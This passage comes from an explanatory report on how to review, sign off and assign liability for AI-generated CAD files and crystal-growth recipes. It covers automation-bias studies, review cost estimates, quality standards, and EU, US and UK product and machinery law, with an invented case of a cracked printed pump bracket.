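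*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* tested real workers in a randomised experiment designed with Siemens. They labelled pictures of electronic products as faultless or defective under time pressure, and explanations from the AI improved their performance. This result should carry over fairly well to inspecting finished parts. It may apply less well to checking designs, because a defect in a picture is easier to explain than a wrong assumption about a pump's load.

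Evidence about engineers reviewing AI-generated designs is thinner. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), people designed gear trains with an AI that ranked possible next steps. One experienced gear designer simply took the top suggestion. When the AI rated all the options equally, he became indecisive and frustrated instead of using his own judgement. Because this describes only one person, it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

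Expert review looks more encouraging in a case from physics. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a physicist working with an AI on a particle detector caught a factor-of-two error, circular reasoning and unsuitable technology choices. Later editing revealed inconsistent numbers and unsupported claims that had gone unnoticed in the original discussion. A second reading is therefore useful even after an expert has challenged the design, but nobody knows how many faults remained.

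Studies of other occupations show how much the reviewer and the task matter:

- In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors shown only a wrong AI label gave a wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 76% for online participants.
- In quiz teams studied in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time when AI systems agreed on a wrong one.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

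None of these percentages should be applied to engineers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks that suited their work. Three of the nine studies that found bias also had experts doing such tasks, and their effects were much weaker. Experts with a real stake in the result may be better at resisting bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on factors such as inexperience and workload as inconclusive.

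The effort result suggests making it as easy to reject a file as to accept it. A reviewer should also write down the expected plate thickness, load and material before seeing the AI's verdict.

The display also affects what a person notices. *Comparing virtual reality and desktop interface for reviewing 3D CAD models* found that people estimated dimensions less accurately on a desktop screen than in virtual reality. ENR's *CII Study Finds Virtual Reality Helps Reduce Design Errors* reports that construction workers with under three years' experience doubled their ability to spot errors in virtual reality. For a bracket, which is simpler than a building, measuring on screen is cheaper than buying a headset.

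### Deciding where to spend review time

de Curtò and colleagues suggest using software on every part, an AI critic on valuable or ambiguous ones, and a person where the critic reports a mismatch. This saves time, but the person never sees a fault that the critic misses. The quadcopter frame would have gone straight to production. A safer version also sends a person every high-consequence design and a random sample of the rest.

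For a particular kind of fault, the value of adding a reviewer is roughly

V = p(m₀ − m₁)C

where p is the chance that the fault is present, m₀ is the chance that existing checks miss it, m₁ is the chance that they still miss it with the new reviewer, and C is the cost if it gets through. The review is worth paying for if V exceeds its price.

In an invented example, the bracket has a 5% chance of a wrong load assumption, which would cause £3,000 of damage. Geometry software can't detect it, so m₀ is 1. An engineer who misses 20% of such errors saves £120 on average, enough to justify an £80 review. A second engineer with the same miss rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first's, saves only another £17. The workshop would do better to spend the next £80 on a load test, which doesn't depend on the same assumption.

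The choice of reviewer should not depend on cost if someone could get hurt. In that case, at least one check should be independent of both the AI and the person who used it, and the reviewer must have the authority to approve the result.

| Output | If a fault gets through | When the fault shows | Sensible review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk ornament | A wasted print | Immediately | The slicing program's checks, then a look at the print |
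| Load-bearing bracket | Damage or injury | Perhaps after months | Software for dimensions, a second model for missing features, an engineer for loads and material, then load and heat tests |
| New recipe: gas hazard | Injury on the first run | Perhaps too late | Software limits, a person who knows the gases, and interlocks |
| New recipe: film quality | A lost run or bad devices | After measurement | A short review by a grower, then a trial run and measurements |

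The growth recipe has two rows in the table because its faults need different reviewers. Three more AI models would probably have missed the outdated deposition rate in Penkov's mirror recipe, so checking film quality requires a trial run. If a recipe uses a toxic gas, someone who knows the gases has to review it before any trial.

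## Signing for release: duties and liability

After the reviews, someone must decide whether to release the file or recipe and answer for that decision. In a small workshop, one person may design, approve and print the pump bracket. In a longer supply chain, several people and companies can stop a bad design, but each may believe another has already checked it.

### Who can stop production

| Party | What it can stop | What it may wrongly assume |
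|---|---|---|
| Designer | The CAD file, before anyone orders a part | The AI system chose a safe thickness |
| Laboratory head | A growth run, or access to the furnace | The grower checked the gases |
| Process engineer | A recipe or machine program in production | The design works, because someone approved the drawing |
| Manufacturer of the finished product | Sales, and a recall if necessary | The supplier tested the part under load |
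| Printing service | An order it cannot or will not make | The customer calculated the strength |
| Equipment maker | Unsafe machine actions, through interlocks | The operator knows what the recipe gives off |
| CAD supplier | Export of an invalid solid | An engineer will read the warnings |
| AI provider | Requests that its filters recognise as dangerous | The user will check the output |

The riskiest gap in responsibility for the bracket is between the designer and the printing service. The service's software may report "no problems found" after checking that the walls are thick enough to print. A hurried designer could mistake that for approval of the bracket's strength, which nobody has checked. The order should therefore name the person responsible for each of the loads, the material and the print direction.

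### What quality standards require

ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, applies to the organisation that designs the bracket, whatever tools it uses. The 2015 edition requires the organisation to verify and validate each design and keep records of both. The organisation must also control the work it buys in, so sending the file to a printing service doesn't transfer these duties. Before release, it must complete the planned checks or get an exception from someone authorised to grant one. The records must identify who authorised the release.

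Another of its requirements matters more for crystal growth. If later measurement cannot confirm the result of a process, the organisation must validate the process itself and revalidate it periodically. For example, inspecting a new wafer would not reveal that the transistors made from its film will fail after six months in service.

AS9102, the aerospace standard for first-article inspection, requires a record of the part, its components, materials and special processes, and the measured result for every characteristic on the drawing. The supplier must repeat all or part of the inspection after any change that could affect the part's fit, form or function, including a change to the machine's control program. A workshop that uses an AI system to rewrite approved G-code may therefore need a new inspection even if the drawing is unchanged.

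Car makers use the production part approval process (PPAP), published by the Automotive Industry Action Group. The supplier normally makes at least 300 consecutive parts on the production equipment, then sends the customer a signed warrant with the supporting results. Regular deliveries begin after the customer approves. For important dimensions, PPAP usually requires a capability index above 1.67, though the customer may accept one between 1.33 and 1.67. The locating holes described earlier, with a Cpk of 0.67, would fail.

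US states also require a licensed engineer to seal the plans for many buildings and public works, and that engineer must have had direct control of the engineering work. Most states exempt manufacturers' own products to some extent, so a pump bracket would not normally need a seal. An engineer who seals an AI-generated design takes the same responsibility for it as for one drawn by a human assistant.

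ISO 9001:2015, AS9102 and PPAP have no separate rules for AI-generated designs. A customer who wants extra checks, such as a record of the model's assumptions, has to put them in the contract.

### What the providers promise

AI companies leave customers to judge whether output is fit for use. OpenAI's terms in force in 2025 required users to evaluate whether output was accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic and Google also warned users to check output before relying on it. Autodesk, a CAD supplier, describes its software as an aid that does not replace professional judgement or independent testing.

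OpenAI's US consumer terms also limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Because companies revise their terms often, a business should save the version in force on the day it generates a file.

Large manufacturing services such as Xometry and Protolabs automatically check uploaded files for features that are difficult to make. Such services typically promise a part that matches the order and disclaim fitness for a particular purpose. Many also prohibit weapon parts and reserve the right to refuse an order, but this does not commit them to screening every design for danger. A service that receives only the bracket's shape cannot judge whether the bracket can hold the pump.

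A customer can pay for extras, such as a material certificate, a full inspection report or an engineer's review, but each has to be listed in the order.

### The EU's new product liability rules

A disclaimer gives much less protection against a claim from an injured person in the EU. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and lets people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must still prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

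The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to those placed before that date. Read literally, neither set of rules covers a bracket first sold on 9 December itself.

A directive also needs national laws to put it into effect. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until Austria acts, a claimant there may have to rely on the older national law, because a directive does not normally impose duties on private companies by itself.

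**Files as products.** The definition of a product now covers software, including AI systems, and "digital manufacturing files", which must contain the information needed to make an object by automatically controlling a machine or tool. The directive's introduction gives the example of a defective CAD file used to 3D-print an object that causes harm, which is very close to the bracket example.

Other outputs are harder to classify. G-code clearly controls a machine, but a written description of a bracket is information, which the directive excludes. The directive also excludes "mere source code", but lawyers could argue either way about an AI-written CadQuery program, because running that source code produces the geometry for the printer.

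A growth recipe raises the same problem. If the furnace loads the recipe and runs it automatically, the file seems to fit the definition. If a grower reads the settings on a screen and types them in, the file looks more like information. No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules.

The supply must also be commercial, though it can be free. A company that gives away bracket files to promote its printers may be liable, but a hobbyist who shares such files outside any business is not. Non-commercial open-source software is similarly exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for its defects.

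Under the directive, people can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. They cannot claim for the defective product itself, or for property used only for professional purposes. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money an agent loses. A semiconductor company whose wafers are ruined by a bad recipe would therefore need to claim under its contract or another national law.

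The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October over reviving such rules.

### Rules for machines and their AI

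Liability law covers compensation after an accident, while machinery law sets requirements that a manufacturer has to meet before it sells a machine, such as a printer or a milling machine. The bracket isn't a machine, but if the complete pump unit is one, the unit's manufacturer has to consider what happens if the bracket breaks.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Webinar* by the Swedish research institute RISE. Until July 2026, AI used as a safety component in a machine could fall directly under the AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved machinery to a separate list, so most of those rules no longer apply to it directly. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

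The high-risk rules start on the same date for other products whose safety components remain under the AI Act. The rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as some uses in employment, start on 2 December 2027.

A component now counts as a safety component in either of two cases:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property.

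An AI system that controls when a furnace's hydrogen valve closes meets the first condition. On an ordinary reading, a sketch-to-CAD tool used in a design office meets neither condition, because it is not a component of the pump unit.

It is less clear whether an agent built into a furnace to adjust growth settings is a safety component. According to the regulation's introduction, AI intended only for automation or better performance has no safety function, so such an agent does not meet the first condition. But if it can release toxic gas by mistake, it may still meet the second. A strong interlock outside the agent's control would support the argument that its failure endangers no one. Even a safety component is high-risk under this part of the Act only if the product also needs an independent conformity assessment.

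Opinions differ on whether the change weakens protection. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that it leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years, because technical standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The legal guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, and notes that manufacturers can meanwhile use the AI Act's standards to show that their AI meets the machinery rules. According to Eurogip, machine makers should in principle not need a separate AI Act assessment on top of the one for the machine.

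Under the original AI Act, the high-risk rules for products, including machines, were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The new date is a year later, and the regulation that set it gave makers of other products the same extra year. The important question is whether the Commission will finish the new requirements on time. Until it does, the general machinery rules cover a furnace that can expose its operator to harmful gas.

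### A cracked bracket

In an imaginary case, a German company sells a pump unit for home workshops in February 2027, after the new law has taken effect there. Its designer used an AI service to turn a sketch of a bracket into a STEP file, then ordered the bracket in plastic from a printing service elsewhere in the EU. Five months later the bracket cracks and the pump falls, breaking the owner's toe and damaging the floor.

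The pump weighs about 1.2 kg and puts a load of 12 N on the end of a plate 100 mm long, 20 mm wide and 4 mm thick. The formula in the strength section gives a maximum stress of 22.5 MPa. As in the earlier example, the plastic's strength is 50 MPa along its layers and 25 MPa across them. Printed flat, the plate would have been 2.2 times as strong as the steady load required. The service printed it standing on end to fit more brackets into the machine, which reduced that margin to 1.1, and the plate failed under the added stress of vibration.

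Nobody had specified a print direction. The designer thought the service would choose one that would make the part strong, and the service assumed the designer would have mentioned it if it mattered.

The owner's strongest claim is against the pump company, which sold the unit under its own name. The claim can cover medical costs, lost income and damage to the floor, but not the pump unit itself, for which the owner would need a refund under sales law. The company is liable for defective components it builds into the unit. It cannot reduce what it owes the owner by blaming the printing service or the AI, and it cannot exclude this liability in its terms of sale.

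The printing service may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. It has a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the pump unit's design or from the company's instructions. In this case, the order did not specify a print orientation. The service could argue that a bracket so weak in one direction was badly designed, while the company could reply that the service chose the orientation that created this weakness in order to save space. If the order had said "print flat", the defence would almost certainly fail.

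The owner could bring a claim against the AI provider, arguing that the STEP file or the AI software was a defective product. Neither argument is strong here, because the same file would have produced a much stronger bracket if printed flat. The claim would be stronger if the designer had confirmed a 4 mm plate and the AI had generated a 3 mm one, which would have raised the stress to 40 MPa.

The file's manufacturer is also uncertain. The AI provider's software generated the file, but the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "has a product designed", which could describe the pump company. A general warning to check the output would not be enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, though it could help the provider in a dispute with the company.

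**The CAD supplier and the printer's manufacturer** risk liability mainly if their own products introduced the fault, for example through a software error that changed the thickness or a faulty heater that weakened the bond between layers.

Once the owner's claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, including documents they have to compile from existing data. If a company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the owner shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, and a pump falling off its bracket may well count. If the case is too technically complex for the owner to prove, showing that a defect is likely can be enough. The company may challenge each of these presumptions, but it needs records to do so.

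| If investigators find | Most exposed | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The weak print direction | Pump company and printing service | The order, drawing and printer's build file |
| The wrong plastic | Pump company and printing service | Material batch number and test piece |
| A 3 mm plate instead of 4 mm | Pump company, and perhaps the AI provider | Confirmed sheet, original AI output and file hash |
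| A load that nobody calculated | Pump company | Written requirements and strength analysis |
| A faulty printer heater | Pump company, printing service and printer's manufacturer | Temperature log and service history |
| A much heavier pump fitted by the owner | Possibly nobody, unless the company should have foreseen it | Instructions and photographs of the broken unit |

If several companies are liable, the owner can recover the full amount from any of them. If the pump company pays €20,000, it can then seek a share from the others under national law and its contracts. If the AI provider's contract validly limits its liability to a year's fees of €240, the pump company could recover at most 1.2% of its payment from the provider, but the limit would not bind the owner.

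If the accident happened in a factory, an injured employee could still claim for the broken toe, but the factory could not use the directive to claim for damage to a floor used only for business.

### The same accident in the United States and the United Kingdom

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Most states hold commercial sellers strictly liable for a part that departs from its intended design. If the design itself is bad, the claimant often has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Suppose a bracket breaks because it wasn't printed flat. If the drawing specified "print flat", the bracket has a manufacturing defect. If the drawing didn't specify an orientation, the claim looks more like one about design, and printing the bracket flat is an obvious alternative.

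US courts have not settled whether a CAD file counts as a product for product liability. In 1991, after readers relied on a mushroom guide and became seriously ill, a federal appeals court refused to treat the book as a product. The court contrasted it with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. G-code is more like a chart than a book, while a written growth recipe could resemble either. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, so AI providers cannot assume that software is exempt.

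In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without fault. It defines a product as goods or electricity, so it covers the printed bracket but probably not a downloaded file. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of these rules in 2025.

| | EU, new rules | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the CAD file a product? | Yes, if it can control manufacture and the supply is commercial | Unsettled | Probably not |
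| Help with technical evidence | Court-ordered disclosure and presumptions | Broad disclosure before trial | Ordinary court disclosure |
| Damage to business property | Not covered if used only professionally | Often covered, apart from the product itself | Not covered by the 1987 Act |

In all three places, the pump company is the easiest target, because it sold the complete product. The AI provider's position varies much more.

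Under the UK Act, a seller may also have a defence if the sale was not part of a business. This could apply to the Cozy aircraft's printed elbow, which the aircraft's owner bought at an airshow. A buyer who needs someone to take responsibility for a part should get the seller's name, the material and an invoice before fitting it.

### What the release record should contain

The EU directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right normally ends ten years after the individual product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. If the pump company sells the same bracket design for six years, it should keep the release record for at least 16 years. By then the AI provider will probably have withdrawn the model, so the company needs to save the original output.

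Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* explains that machines marketed from 20 January 2027 must identify the software they need to operate safely and collect evidence of any intervention with that software. A workshop can keep this evidence with the release record so that investigators can tell whether someone changed the machine or the part.

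The record should include failed checks, because a failure followed by a correction and a successful test is evidence of care. A company may want to delete them because a claimant could obtain them, but that would remove this evidence and a warning for the next engineer. An unexplained failure should limit the release or stop it.

The approver has to be a named person with the authority to refuse. They should state the permitted use when they sign, because "approved" alone could mean that the file opens or that the bracket is safe to use where its failure could injure someone. If one person cannot judge every risk, each specialist should sign for a stated part and one person should make the final decision. Both releases in the table are invented examples.

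| Entry | Plastic pump bracket | MoS2 growth recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Sketch, prompt and confirmed sheet | Target film, furnace description and prompt |
| Model version | Model, agent software, settings and date | The same, plus any decisions the agent may make during growth |
| Assumptions | 12 N load, 40 °C maximum, printed flat | Tube size, boat positions and precursor batches |
| Checks | Dimensions, strength analysis, first-part measurements, and heat and vibration tests | Gas review, interlock tests, repeat runs, and film and device measurements |
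| Failures | First version had a 3 mm plate; designer corrected it and repeated the checks | One run in ten left the wafer bare; cause unknown, so research use only |
| Approver | Design engineer's name, date and permitted load | Laboratory head's name, date and permitted furnace, with a separate gas-safety signature |
| File hash | STEP file, drawing and final printer instructions | Saved recipe and furnace configuration |
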